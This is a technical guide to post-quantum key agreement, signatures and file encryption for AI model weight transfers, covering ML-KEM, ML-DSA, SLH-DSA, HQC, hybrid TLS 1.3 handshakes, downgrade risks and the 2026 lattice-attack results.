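The figures below for ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA come from the FIPS documents, and those for HQC come from its designers' 2025 specification. Categories 1, 3 and 5 mean that breaking the algorithm should be at least as hard as finding an AES key of 128, 192 or 256 bits, respectively. Category 2 means it should be at least as hard as finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. The "s" versions of SLH-DSA have smaller signatures, and the "f" versions sign faster.

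| Algorithm | Category | Public key (bytes) | Ciphertext or signature (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 1 | 800 | 768 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 3 | 1,184 | 1,088 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 5 | 1,568 | 1,568 |
| HQC-1 | 1 | 2,241 | 4,433 |
| HQC-3 | 3 | 4,514 | 8,978 |
| HQC-5 | 5 | 7,237 | 14,421 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2 | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3 | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 5 | 2,592 | 4,627 |
| SLH-DSA-128s / 128f | 1 | 32 | 7,856 / 17,088 |
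| SLH-DSA-192s / 192f | 3 | 48 | 16,224 / 35,664 |
| SLH-DSA-256s / 256f | 5 | 64 | 29,792 / 49,856 |

*Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) describes the extra communication as the one major drawback of lattice-based algorithms. An ML-KEM-768 exchange takes 2,272 bytes, compared with 64 for the elliptic-curve method X25519. That is a burden for a web server that handles millions of short connections, but even an HQC-5 exchange adds only about two parts in 100 million to a one-terabyte transfer.

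NIST chose HQC in March 2025 as a backup in case someone breaks ML-KEM, and planned to finish the standard in 2027. HQC uses error-correcting codes, which also let a phone recover a message from a noisy signal. The sender encodes a secret and adds so much noise that only the receiver can decode it, using a private key to remove most of the noise and the code to correct the rest. An attack on the lattice problems behind ML-KEM would not automatically work against HQC. However, HQC also uses shifted copies of matrix rows to save space, and this kind of structure has made cryptographers nervous about ML-KEM.

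### Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results found by an unreleased Claude model. It also released a version of the main claims written for the proof checker Lean, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. The paper that caused alarm gives a quantum algorithm for certain module-lattice problems of the kind on which the security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA is based.

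The algorithm's running time, ignoring smaller factors, is n^(poly(k) log n), where n is the degree, k is the rank and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. The formula comes from *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, several of whom had received the results two weeks earlier.

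A simplified formula, n^(log₂ n), where n is the degree, shows why this matters in theory. It gives 256^8, or 2^64, steps at degree 256 and 512^9, or 2^81, steps at degree 512. An exponential attack that took 2^256 steps at degree 256 would take 2^512 at degree 512. A larger degree therefore adds far less security against quantum computers than the exponential increase cryptographers had expected.

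The actual algorithm needs far more than 2^64 operations at degree 256, because the rank and other factors greatly increase the number. CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it needs. Even under assumptions that favour the attacker, 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions. For comparison, NIST estimates that finding an AES-128 key, its benchmark for ML-KEM-512, takes about 2^143 elementary operations on ordinary computers. The older attacks, which ignore the lattice's structure, therefore need far fewer operations at the sizes used in practice, and even they are far from feasible.

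The algorithm gains its advantage only at extremely large degrees (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). NIST's lattice standards use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising the rank, which makes the attack much slower.

Before the paper came out, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson concluded in his post *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that some of the main post-quantum schemes "are not really 'post-quantum' at all". He revised this assessment after seeing the paper, adding that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve how the running time depends on rank (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*). Such an improvement is probably the development to watch for. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon but doesn't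 know whether the improvements will make real keys easier to break.

Anthropic's other three papers increased its confidence in unstructured lattices, which lack the repeating pattern. Anthropic found no better attack on them, and no better attack of any kind that runs on ordinary computers. In a footnote, CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that do run on ordinary computers. These build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. The attacks are only slightly faster than exponential, and CIRG still describes the best attacks known before Anthropic's as far beyond practical reach.

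CIRG advised continuing the transition, because stopping would leave people on RSA and elliptic curves, which need far fewer quantum resources to break. It recommended the highest security level each application can support, hybrids that combine algorithms based on different mathematics, and systems whose owners can replace an algorithm quickly. It also asked NIST to standardise more alternatives. Ryan advised those who already use ML-KEM or ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while changing keys in a hurry is more dangerous than the attack. NIST reaffirmed its confidence in the standards on 3 December, according to Eurasia Review's *The NSA's Quantum Warning Should Change What The World Buys* (2026).

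### Luo, HAWK and Simon

Earlier claims in 2026 would have been far more damaging if they had held up. In May, *Module Lattice Security (Part IV)* (Luo, 2026) claimed a polynomial-time quantum attack on ML-KEM and related schemes. The attack would have needed about 1,400 logical qubits and 100 million gates, roughly what Google's researchers estimate for breaking 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography. ML-KEM would then have offered almost no advantage over the methods it replaces. CIRG's November statement is incompatible with Luo's claim because it called the best earlier attacks impractical, which CIRG's members would hardly have done if they believed the claim.

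HAWK, a proposed signature scheme with small signatures, was the only lattice-based scheme among the nine candidates in the third round of NIST's search for additional signatures, according to The Hacker News (2026). In July Anthropic described how one of its researchers and its Mythos Preview model had found a weakness in HAWK after working together for a week. The weakness, a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice, cut its effective key strength in half, so the designers would have had to double the key size, CyberScoop reported. The attack ran in a few hours against a deliberately weakened version. HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and its team withdrew it. The attack does not carry over to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which rely on a different lattice problem. It is still worrying because it needed no new mathematics, only known tools that nobody had combined in this way.

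Then on 31 July Simon (2026), a member of Amazon's cryptography group whose early work helped inspire Shor's algorithm, claimed a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, the task of finding a hidden symmetry like those of a regular polygon. Other researchers had already shown that a fast solution to this problem would also solve learning with errors, so the claim threatened unstructured lattices as well. About two weeks later Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved that Simon's approach cannot lead to an efficient solution, according to the certificate company Keyfactor. Simon published a reply and a revised draft in October, but the three have not withdrawn their result.

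A less noticed paper by Weiqiang Wen and Jinwei Zheng may stay relevant for longer. *A Peer-Reviewed CRYPTO 2026 Paper Just Gave ML-KEM's Foundation a New Quantum Target* (2026) explains that they proved the problem behind ML-KEM is equivalent, for a quantum computer, to a structured version of a dihedral coset problem. This gives attackers a new problem to work on, but the paper doesn't solve it.

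Both successful attacks, on HAWK and on module lattices of very high degree, exploited extra structure. Aaronson says he never got a fully convincing answer when he asked why NIST had not accepted larger keys in exchange for lattices with less structure, and these attacks support his complaint. For web traffic, the reason is probably bandwidth. FrodoKEM, a well-studied scheme that uses unstructured lattices, needs about 43 KB per exchange at its highest security level, 14 times as much as ML-KEM-1024, but the difference is negligible for a developer sending a terabyte of weights.

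### The dispute over hybrids

A hybrid key agreement runs two methods side by side and hashes both results into one key, so an attacker has to break both. Many post-quantum connections work this way. Firefox's preferred key agreement is a hybrid of ML-KEM-768 and X25519, and 52% of the TLS connections it opens already have post-quantum protection, according to Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, a member of CIRG, recommended combining several systems in comments separate from the group's joint statement, Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reported.

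The NSA prefers single algorithms to hybrids. In its 2024 FAQ, it expressed confidence in the algorithms it chose for CNSA 2.0, its rules for national security systems, and said it would not require hybrids for security. The White House budget office (OMB) has warned that hybrids add complexity. CNSA 2.0 allows ML-KEM-1024 for key agreement and ML-DSA-87 for signatures, alongside AES-256 and SHA-384 or SHA-512. It also allows LMS and XMSS, but only for signing software and firmware. It does not include SLH-DSA, HQC, or the smaller versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

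The NSA is not completely opposed to hybrids, though. Its December 2026 advisory refers organisations to the hybrid methods for TLS 1.3, while the appendix still requires ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, explains that the agency insists on the largest sizes because it wants the same 256-bit security level everywhere, so the requirement does not mean that it distrusts the smaller ones.

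Confidence in ML-KEM was a stronger argument for using it alone before November. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) disputes a typical version of that argument from June, which held that no known attack exploiting ML-KEM's module structure did better than generic methods at the sizes in use. The cryptography company PQShield (2026) had reached the same conclusion about known attacks in March, for ranks 2, 3 and 4. Both statements are still true after Anthropic's result, but an attack has now exploited that structure at other sizes, so there is less reason to assume they will remain true for ten years.

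The complexity argument against combining two key-agreement methods is weak. The methods run independently, the combining step is one hash, and browsers and cloud providers have already done most of the engineering. Software bugs are also the most common cause of failure, and a second method protects against a bug in the first. Mozilla also reduces that risk by using formally verified code for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which has a mathematical proof that it does what the standard requires.

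OMB's argument is stronger for signatures. The developer needs two keys, two signatures and a certificate format that can hold both. Every receiver also has to verify both signatures, because a receiver that accepts either one is only as secure as the weaker algorithm.

A newer objection is that the classical half of a hybrid may already be broken. Valsorda reads the NSA's advisory as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves, including X25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He considers the larger curve P-384 a possible stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so their appearance in the new advisory proves little. Mozilla assumes that well-resourced states can now break at least one widely used classical system, but it still prefers the hybrid with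 X25519. That makes sense, because a hybrid with one broken half is as strong as the other half, though a developer counting on two layers of protection would have only one.

The classical half of a hybrid also doesn't protect against a quantum attack on lattices. Anyone with a machine large enough to run an improved version of Anthropic's algorithm could use Shor's algorithm to break X25519 or P-384 too. The classical half protects against a flaw in ML-KEM only until Q-day, after which even traffic recorded earlier loses that protection. That may cover most of the useful life of weights that lose their value in two years, but weights that must stay secret for ten years need a second post-quantum method. CIRG's wording about different mathematical foundations fits a pair of post-quantum methods better than it fits the hybrids in today's browsers.

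### Three uses, three choices

For a weight transfer, the developer should use ML-KEM-1024 in a hybrid with P-384. TLS 1.3 has a standard combination of the two, which adds about 3.3 KB per connection. ML-KEM-1024 follows the advice of both CIRG and the NSA, and its rank, the highest in ML-KEM, gives the best available protection if someone improves Anthropic's attack. If the other end supports only ML-KEM-768 with X25519, the developer should use that rather than wait, because delay means more transfers under classical key agreement. A customer bound by the NSA's rules may insist on ML-KEM-1024 alone, which is also far better than waiting.

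Weights that have to stay secret for ten years justify another layer of encryption. The developer can encrypt the file's AES key with a second post-quantum method before the file enters the TLS connection. FrodoKEM is available now, and Germany's federal information security office recommends it. It still relies on lattices, though not structured ones, so HQC would give more variety once NIST has finished the standard. Neither is on the NSA's list, but that matters less for an additional layer. If the developer generates separate secrets for the two layers, a flaw in the added one would still leave the ML-KEM protection in place.

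SLH-DSA-256s is the best choice for a signature that must last ten years, such as those the disconnected device will check until 2037. The device may have no way to change its verification algorithm, so the developer should pick the one least likely to need replacing. An unpredictable mathematical discovery could break a lattice signature, whereas a hash-based signature fails only if the hash function does. Every signature scheme here already depends on a hash for the file's fingerprint, so adding ML-DSA would bring no mathematical benefit. The Ethereum researcher Justin Drake drew the same lesson for cryptocurrencies, saying that Anthropic's results vindicated plans to use only hash-based signatures, as quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

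The signature is 29,792 bytes, which is negligible compared with a terabyte, and slow signing is not a problem for a developer that publishes a few releases a year. LMS signatures are much smaller, typically 1 to 3 KB, and the NSA accepts them for firmware. If the developer can guarantee that it will never use a one-time key twice, LMS is the better choice for a national security customer or for a device whose start-up code has very little memory.

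For a short instruction to a small device, signature size matters more. Suppose a "stop" command travels over a radio link that carries 10 kilobits a second. An SLH-DSA-256s signature would take 24 seconds to arrive, an ML-DSA-87 signature 3.7 seconds, and an ML-DSA-44 signature 1.9 seconds. FN-DSA-512, another lattice signature that NIST selected, would take only half a second. But it is hard to implement safely, and its lattice combines a rank of only 2 with a degree of 512, so an improved version of Anthropic's attack might threaten it first.

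ML-DSA-87 is the sensible default, and ML-DSA-44 is adequate where the link or the device's memory is too limited for the larger version. Relying on lattices is an acceptable risk here because an instruction matters only for a short time. If a new attack weakens ML-DSA, the developer can send the device a new verification key and new software, signed with the hash-based key that the device trusts for updates. A device that can't accept such an update should check hash-based signatures on its instructions too, even if that slows a stop command.

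## Setting up the encrypted connection for a weight transfer

Before the training cluster can send the example model to the data centre, the two ends have to agree on an AES key while someone may be recording the line. In TLS they do this in the handshake, the exchange of messages that opens every connection. *Hybrid Key Exchange in TLS 1.3*, by Stebila, Fluhrer and Gueron, describes a general method for running a classical and a post-quantum key agreement together in that handshake. The internet standard RFC 10024, *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*, by Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, applies the method to ML-KEM and defines three combinations, which TLS calls groups. The most common is X25519MLKEM768. The group that pairs P-384 with ML-KEM-1024 is the better choice for weights and works the same way with larger numbers.

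### The hybrid handshake step by step

The cluster opens the connection, so it is the client, and the data centre's machine is the server.

1. The cluster generates a fresh key pair for each method and sends both public keys in its first message, the ClientHello. The ML-KEM-768 key takes 1,184 bytes and the X25519 key 32, which makes 1,216. The same message lists the TLS versions and groups that the cluster accepts.
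2. The server checks that the ML-KEM key is well formed (every number in it must be below 3,329) and aborts if it isn't. It then encapsulates a random secret, which produces a 1,088-byte ciphertext, and generates its own 32-byte X25519 key. It returns both in the ServerHello, for a total of 1,120 bytes.
3. The cluster checks the ciphertext's length and decapsulates it, so both ends hold the same 32-byte ML-KEM secret. Each end also combines its own X25519 private key with the other's public key to get a second 32-byte secret. If that secret is all zeros, which a maliciously chosen key can cause, the connection ends there.
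4. Both ends join the two secrets into one string of 64 bytes, with the ML-KEM secret first.

TLS then turns the 64 bytes into an AES key with HKDF, a hash-based function with two operations. Extract mixes a new secret into an existing one, and Expand derives further keys from the result. Rescorla (2026), in *RFC 9846*, the current TLS 1.3 standard, gives the full sequence, which in slightly simplified form is:

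- early secret = Extract(zeros, pre-shared key), with zeros in place of the key if there is none
- handshake secret = Extract(early secret, the 64 bytes)
- main secret = Extract(handshake secret, zeros)
- client traffic secret = Expand(main secret, hash of the handshake messages)
- AES key = Expand(client traffic secret, "key")

The handshake secret also yields temporary keys for the rest of the handshake, in which the server sends its certificate and signs a hash of the messages so far. The client sends the weights to the server, so the client traffic secret protects them. A separate secret protects the server's replies.

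An attacker who breaks X25519 learns the last 32 bytes of the 64-byte shared secret. Without the first 32, the attacker can't compute the handshake secret or anything derived from it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues warn that the security analysis depends on how TLS hashes the whole handshake into its keys. An engineer who copies only the joining step into a home-made transfer tool therefore can't assume the tool is secure.

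A bad random number generator can defeat both halves of the key exchange at once, because the server draws its X25519 private key and its random ML-KEM value from the same generator. An attacker with a quantum computer can recover the X25519 key from a recorded handshake, and that key comes directly from the generator's output. If that output reveals the generator's internal state, the attacker can then work out the ML-KEM value too. An attacker who can connect as a client may not need a quantum computer, because decapsulation gives the client the server's exact random ML-KEM value, which the attacker can use to attack the generator.

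The larger group, SecP384r1MLKEM1024, sends 1,665 bytes in each direction and produces an 80-byte secret with the P-384 part first. The order matters only for US government certification, because NIST requires the first secret to come from an approved method and be computed by certified software. A developer can therefore sell a certified product with uncertified ML-KEM code, so a customer that cares about the post-quantum half should ask about it separately. The official registry of TLS groups marks only X25519MLKEM768 as recommended, so an administrator may have to enable the larger group manually.

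In *Analysis of Hybrid Key Exchange and Standalone ML-KEM in TLS 1.3*, Sardar (2026) prefers hybrid key exchange to ML-KEM alone until a quantum computer can completely break the classical half of the hybrid.

### What the handshake adds to a terabyte

The two key shares in X25519MLKEM768 total 2,336 bytes, just over two billionths of the example model's 10^12 bytes. A 10-gigabit line carries them in under 2 microseconds.

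Ordinary encryption adds far more data than the key exchange does. TLS cuts the file into records of up to 16,384 bytes and adds 22 bytes to each for a header, a type marker and an authentication tag. The example model needs about 61 million records, which adds 1.34 GB, more than half a million times the size of the key exchange. Sending that extra data takes only about one second, so the size of ML-KEM is not a reasonable argument for leaving a weight transfer unprotected.

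### Key limits and key updates

One AES key shouldn't encrypt the whole terabyte. AES-GCM, the usual mode, encrypts a running counter to produce 16-byte blocks, which it combines with the data. Under one key these blocks never repeat, whereas random blocks occasionally would. After enough data, the missing repeats start to reveal statistical information about the contents. AES-256 has the same limit as AES-128 because both use 16-byte blocks.

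Rescorla limits each key to 2^24.5 full-size records, about 24 million, which leaves an attacker an advantage of about one in 10^17. Those records hold 389 GB, which a 10-gigabit line carries in just over five minutes, so the example model needs three keys. The sender must change the key or close the connection before reaching the limit, while the previous standard, quoted in *Limits on Key Usage*, only recommended a change. The IRTF, a research group that works alongside the internet's standards body, explains that TLS assumes records of equal size to make the limit easy to apply. The sender then only has to count records. But receivers aren't supposed to enforce the limit, so a developer whose software never changes the key may see no error.

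The ordinary way to change the key in mid-connection is a key update. Each end computes

new traffic secret = Expand(old traffic secret, "traffic upd")

and derives a new AES key from the result. The only secret input is the old traffic secret, so someone who breaks the original key exchange can apply the same formula twice and read all three parts of the model. The update does help in the other direction. Expand is hard to reverse, so an attacker who steals the third key from a server's memory can't work back to the first two if the server has deleted them.

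*Extended Key Update for Transport Layer Security (TLS) 1.3* (Tschofenig, Tüxen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stronger key update. One end sends a new key share, the other replies with its own, and both mix the resulting shared secret into the main secret. An attacker who broke the first exchange would then have to break the second as well. The new exchange has to use the same group as the first, so a connection that began with plain X25519 would use it again and still lack post-quantum protection.

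The proposal is still a draft and is mainly meant to help long-lived connections recover after someone steals a key. It doesn't stop an attacker who still holds the current keys and can alter traffic, unless the two ends authenticate each other again. For a 13-minute transfer, opening a new connection achieves much the same with existing software.

### One connection or a hundred

Suppose the cluster splits the example model into 100 pieces of 10 GB and sends each over its own connection. The hybrid key exchanges then take 234 KB in total, and no connection comes near the 389 GB limit. Stealing one AES key exposes a hundredth of the file, and an attacker who recorded all the traffic has to break 100 key exchanges to get the complete model. The extra exchanges would add little protection if someone found an attack on ML-KEM that needs little computation.

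These advantages depend on 100 independent exchanges, but some software may reuse one key share for several connections to save time. *AUTH48* (Ginoza, 2026), an email about the final edits to the TLS standard, records a consensus to prohibit this, although older software may still do it.

Session tickets are another shortcut, used to make later connections faster. After one full handshake, the server gives the client a ticket, and both ends derive a pre-shared key for it from the first connection's secrets. TLS allows them to combine that key with a fresh key exchange or to use it alone. If they use it alone, anyone who breaks the first exchange can read all 100 connections. Tickets also let the client send "early data" before the server has answered. Only the ticket's key protects this data, and an attacker may be able to replay it. A weight transfer gains nothing noticeable from either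 feature, so the developer should turn both off.

TLS does not link the 100 connections. A receiver can tell from TLS when one of them ends too early, but not when a piece never arrived or went into the wrong place, so it has to check the hash of the reassembled file. Splitting the transfer also gives the developer 100 chances, rather than one, to send weights over a misconfigured connection.

On balance, a modest number of parallel connections is better than a single one, mainly because it limits the damage from a stolen key. A single connection with a hybrid handshake and working key updates is also sound.

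### Downgrade attacks

A downgrade attack works only if both ends still accept something weaker. Suppose the cluster offers X25519MLKEM768 and plain X25519. An attacker on the line deletes the hybrid from the ClientHello so that the server will choose X25519, hoping to decrypt the recorded transfer after Q-day. TLS 1.3 defeats this simple attack because the server signs a hash of the messages it received, and the cluster checks the signature against the messages it sent. These differ, so the cluster aborts the connection.

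An interceptor can't force a TLS 1.3 connection back to classical key exchange without forging the server's signature, so Cloudflare's warning about such downgrades is too broad. An attacker who can forge the signature doesn't need a downgrade, because it is easier to pose as the data centre and complete the hybrid exchange. But a transfer can still end up with classical key exchange in several ordinary ways.

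The most dangerous kind of fallback is an automatic retry. A hybrid ClientHello is too big for a standard 1,500-byte network packet, and some old firewalls mishandle a ClientHello split across two packets. An engineer may have fixed this by making the software retry with X25519 alone when the first attempt fails. An attacker then only has to block the hybrid attempts. The cluster will offer the weaker method, and the signature check will pass because nobody has altered the handshake messages. The POODLE attack of 2014 exploited the same kind of retry to push browsers back to SSL 3.0, a predecessor of TLS. According to Cloudflare, servers had kept SSL 3.0 for compatibility, and getting rid of it took years.

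In practice, a connection over TLS 1.2 always uses classical key exchange, since the hybrid groups exist only for TLS 1.3. That won't change, because TLS 1.2 and all earlier versions are frozen (Stanger, 2026, *TLS 1.3 & Post-Quantum Cryptography*). A transfer can also revert to classical key exchange without an attacker, for instance when someone restores an old version of the software at one end.

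The same remedy works in each case: both ends refuse everything except the hybrid groups.

| Setting | Training cluster (client) | Data centre (server) |
|---|---|---|
| TLS version | Offer only 1.3 | Refuse anything older |
| Groups | Offer SecP384r1MLKEM1024, and X25519MLKEM768 only where a site needs it | Accept only the same groups |
| Failed handshake | Stop and alert staff; never retry with a classical group | Abort and log the failure |
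| Tickets and early data | Off | Off |
| Check on each connection | Read the agreed group from the TLS software before sending any weights | Log the agreed group |

The check in the last row is worth adding even if the other settings are right, because it detects if someone later changes them.

These settings are stricter than the TLS standard. Rescorla's list of required features, which applies unless a standard for a particular use overrides it, includes key exchange with P-256 but not ML-KEM. A product can therefore comply fully with TLS 1.3 and offer no post-quantum protection, so a purchase contract should name the key-exchange groups. Vought gives US civilian agencies until 2 January 2030 to support TLS 1.3. That requirement is weak for the same reason, although the memorandum also tells agencies to make sure devices can be restricted to acceptable algorithms. The NSA goes further and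 advises organisations to turn on the post-quantum settings and remove the weaker elliptic-curve and Diffie-Hellman options, according to iTnews.

The NSA accepts TLS 1.2 with its older approved algorithms on servers that can't run TLS 1.3, as long as the owner records the exception. This is reasonable for a system that has to keep running, but a developer shouldn't send secret weights to such a server, so the transfer should fail if the bank's server can't complete the handshake.

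### Where the protection ends along the route

A hybrid handshake protects the data only as far as the machine that completed it, which may not be the machine that will run the model. Load balancers, which spread connections over many servers, and delivery networks, which keep copies of files close to customers, often decrypt the data and open a second connection to pass it on. Rescorla notes that the security analysis of TLS applies to each connection separately. The cluster's connection to a load balancer may use X25519MLKEM768 while the load balancer's other connection uses plain X25519, and nothing in the cluster's handshake would reveal this.

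The load balancer also holds the weights in readable form, so whoever controls it can copy them without breaking any cryptography. Developers can avoid this by having the load balancer forward the encrypted bytes without decrypting them, or by encrypting the file itself before the transfer.

Links between data centres often use IPsec, which encrypts all traffic between two sites. Its key agreement traditionally uses Diffie-Hellman. Cloudflare reports that equipment makers shipped incompatible post-quantum versions of IPsec, and that this delayed adoption by years. Standards now exist, but as of June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA still didn't count post-quantum routers, firewalls and switches as widely available, though it did count cloud platforms and web servers.

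A classical IPsec link doesn't weaken the protection of weights that cross it inside a hybrid TLS connection. If an old transfer tool can't use ML-KEM, the developer can send its traffic through a post-quantum tunnel, as Cloudflare recommends for systems that haven't been upgraded yet, but the tunnel protects the data only between the two gateways.

Engineers also copy large files with tools that run over SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to remote machines. OpenSSH, the most common implementation, has used a hybrid of ML-KEM-768 and X25519 for key exchange by default since version 10.0 in 2025. If the other end runs an old version, the connection may use a classical method unless an administrator has disabled those methods. An engineer who copies the weights over such a connection to debug a problem could expose them even if the official transfer route is protected.

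Most of the traffic may be inside the data centre. A data centre that runs 50 copies of the example model receives 1 TB from outside, and its storage system then sends 50 TB to the servers. Some operators leave these internal links unencrypted for speed, and others use TLS with classical keys.

5G core networks have the same problem because their internal services connect over TLS and their sites over IPsec, both with classical key exchange. Rathi, Chopra and colleagues (2025) designed post-quantum replacements in *QORE* and found that ML-KEM added only minor overhead. An AI cluster moves much more data per connection, so the relative overhead of the key exchange is even smaller.

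Cloudflare considers the risk from recorded traffic lower inside a private network, because an attacker has to get in first. But an attacker who gets in can copy weights from an unencrypted link and use them the same day, so the operator should encrypt those links first, without waiting for every machine in the cluster to support ML-KEM.

### How common post-quantum key agreement is

In October 2025, Cloudflare announced that more than half of the human traffic reaching its network used post-quantum encryption. By June 2026 the share of browser traffic had passed two-thirds. Cloudflare attributes the rapid adoption to the TLS community settling on one group, X25519MLKEM768.

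These figures are weak evidence about weight transfers. They come from one company and cover the connection between a browser and that company's network, not the connection from there to the website's own server. Browsers also update themselves every few weeks, while server software may stay the same for years. The header of Ginoza's email, sent in April 2026, records plain X25519 between Google's mail servers and those of the IETF, the body that publishes the TLS standard. That is only one message, but both organisations have deep expertise in the subject.

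Developers should therefore measure their own transfers, counting bytes as well as connections. If a million small requests use the hybrid but the one connection carrying the example model doesn't, the model is sent without post-quantum protection even though 99.9999% of the connections have it.

### Alternatives for a few fixed sites

A developer with three data centres could avoid public-key cryptography by giving each pair of sites a pre-shared key, 32 random bytes that a trusted person carries between them. TLS mixes this key into the first step of its key schedule, so an attacker who doesn't have it can't compute any of the later secrets, even after breaking both X25519 and ML-KEM. Each site also uses the key to authenticate the other, so an impostor can't get in with a forged certificate.

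Pre-shared keys are difficult to manage across many sites. If every pair of sites has its own key, three sites need three keys and 100 sites need 4,950. When a pre-shared key is used alone, anyone who later steals it can decrypt every recorded transfer it protected. Combining it with a hybrid key exchange prevents this, because the thief would still have to break the exchange. Rathi and colleagues list a similar combination of ML-KEM and a pre-shared key for IPsec.

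According to MeriTalk, the US Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, told its components in a November 2025 memo to phase out pre-shared keys as a defence against quantum computers by the end of 2030 and immediately barred them from testing or buying commercial products of that kind. Systems that distributed symmetric keys before 2010 are exempt. Vought likewise advises civilian agencies to avoid protocols based on symmetric keys.

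Neither MeriTalk's account nor Vought's memorandum gives a technical reason. The most likely one is the burden of delivering, storing and replacing secret keys across thousands of systems. That burden is much smaller for three sites that add a pre-shared key to a hybrid exchange, and the addition is worthwhile for weights that must stay secret for ten years. A developer that sells products to the department should leave the pre-shared key out of those products.

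A courier can instead carry the whole model on an encrypted disk, with the AES key delivered separately. Carrying one terabyte on a 12-hour trip averages 185 megabits per second, about 54 times slower than the 10-gigabit line, but leaves no network handshake for an attacker to record. This is the only option for the disconnected device. For connected sites, the main drawback is that every update needs another trip.

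Connected sites can make better use of a courier by having the courier deliver keys. A million 32-byte keys take only 32 MB. If the sites use a new key for each transfer and then erase it, someone who breaks in later won't find a key that decrypts earlier traffic. The courier could still copy the keys on the way, which is another reason to keep the hybrid exchange.

In quantum key distribution, one site sends single photons in randomly chosen states and the other measures them. An eavesdropper who measures the photons on the way disturbs some of their states, which the two sites detect by comparing a sample of their results. They then use the remaining results to make a shared AES key. The security of that key doesn't depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve.

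However, the two sites have to compare results over an ordinary channel, and they need a pre-shared key or a signature to be sure who is at the other end. Fibre also absorbs photons, so long routes usually need relay stations that hold the key in readable form. Cloudflare says the method can't work at the scale of the internet because it needs specialised hardware and dedicated physical links.

The Department of War's memo prohibits its components from testing, buying or using quantum key distribution or quantum random number generators for security unless they get an exception. MeriTalk gives no technical reason for the ban, but the practical case against quantum key distribution is strong even for three sites. The sites would first need a pre-shared key or trusted signatures, and a courier who can deliver a pre-shared key could also deliver a million keys, leaving little need for quantum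 key distribution to supply more.

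## Encrypting the weight files and controlling who gets the key

TLS encrypts the example model only in transit, so the data centre stores a readable one-terabyte copy, and the training cluster holds another. Both sites then make more copies, because storage systems take snapshots, delivery networks keep caches, and administrators make backups that may outlast the model by years. Disk encryption protects these copies if someone steals a drive, but not if someone logs in to the running system and copies the file.

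The developer can encrypt the weight file before it leaves the training cluster and decrypt it only on the machines that run the model. The encrypted file can then pass through load balancers and sit on backup tapes without exposing the weights, as long as no one unauthorized can get the key.

### Locking one file for five sites

Envelope encryption encrypts the weights with a random AES-256 key, the file key, and then encrypts that 32-byte key separately for each recipient. If the developer sends the example model to five sites, each with its own ML-KEM-1024 public key, it encrypts the weights once and makes five encrypted copies of the file key.

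1. The training cluster generates a new file key, which it will never use for another file or a later version.
2. It divides the terabyte into 1,000 sections of 1 GB and derives a separate AES key for each section from the file key. This keeps every key far below the 389 GB limit that TLS sets for AES-GCM.
3. It encrypts each section in numbered pieces of 1 MB. Each piece gets a 16-byte authentication tag that also covers its number and the total number of pieces, so the receiver will notice if someone swaps or removes any.
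4. For each site, it encapsulates to the site's public key, which produces a random 32-byte secret and a 1,568-byte ciphertext. ML-KEM can't lock the file key directly because the sender doesn't get to choose the secret. The cluster therefore hashes the secret into a "wrapping key" and encrypts the file key with that, which takes 40 bytes.
5. It puts the five ciphertexts and the five locked copies of the file key in a header at the start of the file.

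To open the file, a site decapsulates its own ciphertext, recomputes the wrapping key, unlocks the file key and decrypts the pieces.

| Part of the encrypted file | Bytes added |
|---|---|
| Tags for 1 million pieces | 16,000,000 |
| Five ML-KEM-1024 ciphertexts | 7,840 |
| Five locked copies of the file key | 200 |
| Optional: five P-384 keys for a hybrid | 485 |
| Optional: five FrodoKEM ciphertexts for ten-year weights | about 108,000 |

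Even with both options, the encrypted file is less than 0.002% larger than the original.

A hybrid needs more care here than in TLS, because a file header has no handshake to hash into the keys. NIST's guidance on KEMs, SP 800-227, encourages but does not require methods of combining the two secrets that stay secure even if an attacker can submit altered ciphertexts and observe the results. John Mattsson of Ericsson quoted this advice in the discussion that followed Moody's announcement, *SP 800-227 is published* (2025), and wants NIST to make it a requirement for ML-KEM hybrids after 2035. A developer can get this protection now by hashing both secrets together with both ciphertexts and both public keys, so that changing any of them produces a different wrapping key.

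Any one of the five private keys opens the file, so the file is only as secure as the weakest encryption used on a copy of the file key. If four sites use ML-KEM but the developer encrypts a copy of the file key with RSA for a bank with old equipment, an attacker with a quantum computer can recover the file key from the bank's copy and open the file, even if they copied the file from one of the other sites. Encrypting the bank's version of the file with a separate file key would limit this risk to that version.

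Adding a sixth site takes another 1,608 bytes and leaves the encrypted terabyte unchanged. To remove a site, the developer can delete its entry from the header, but a site that has opened the file may have kept the file key or the weights, and no cryptography can take those back. The developer can still encrypt the next version's file key for only the four remaining sites.

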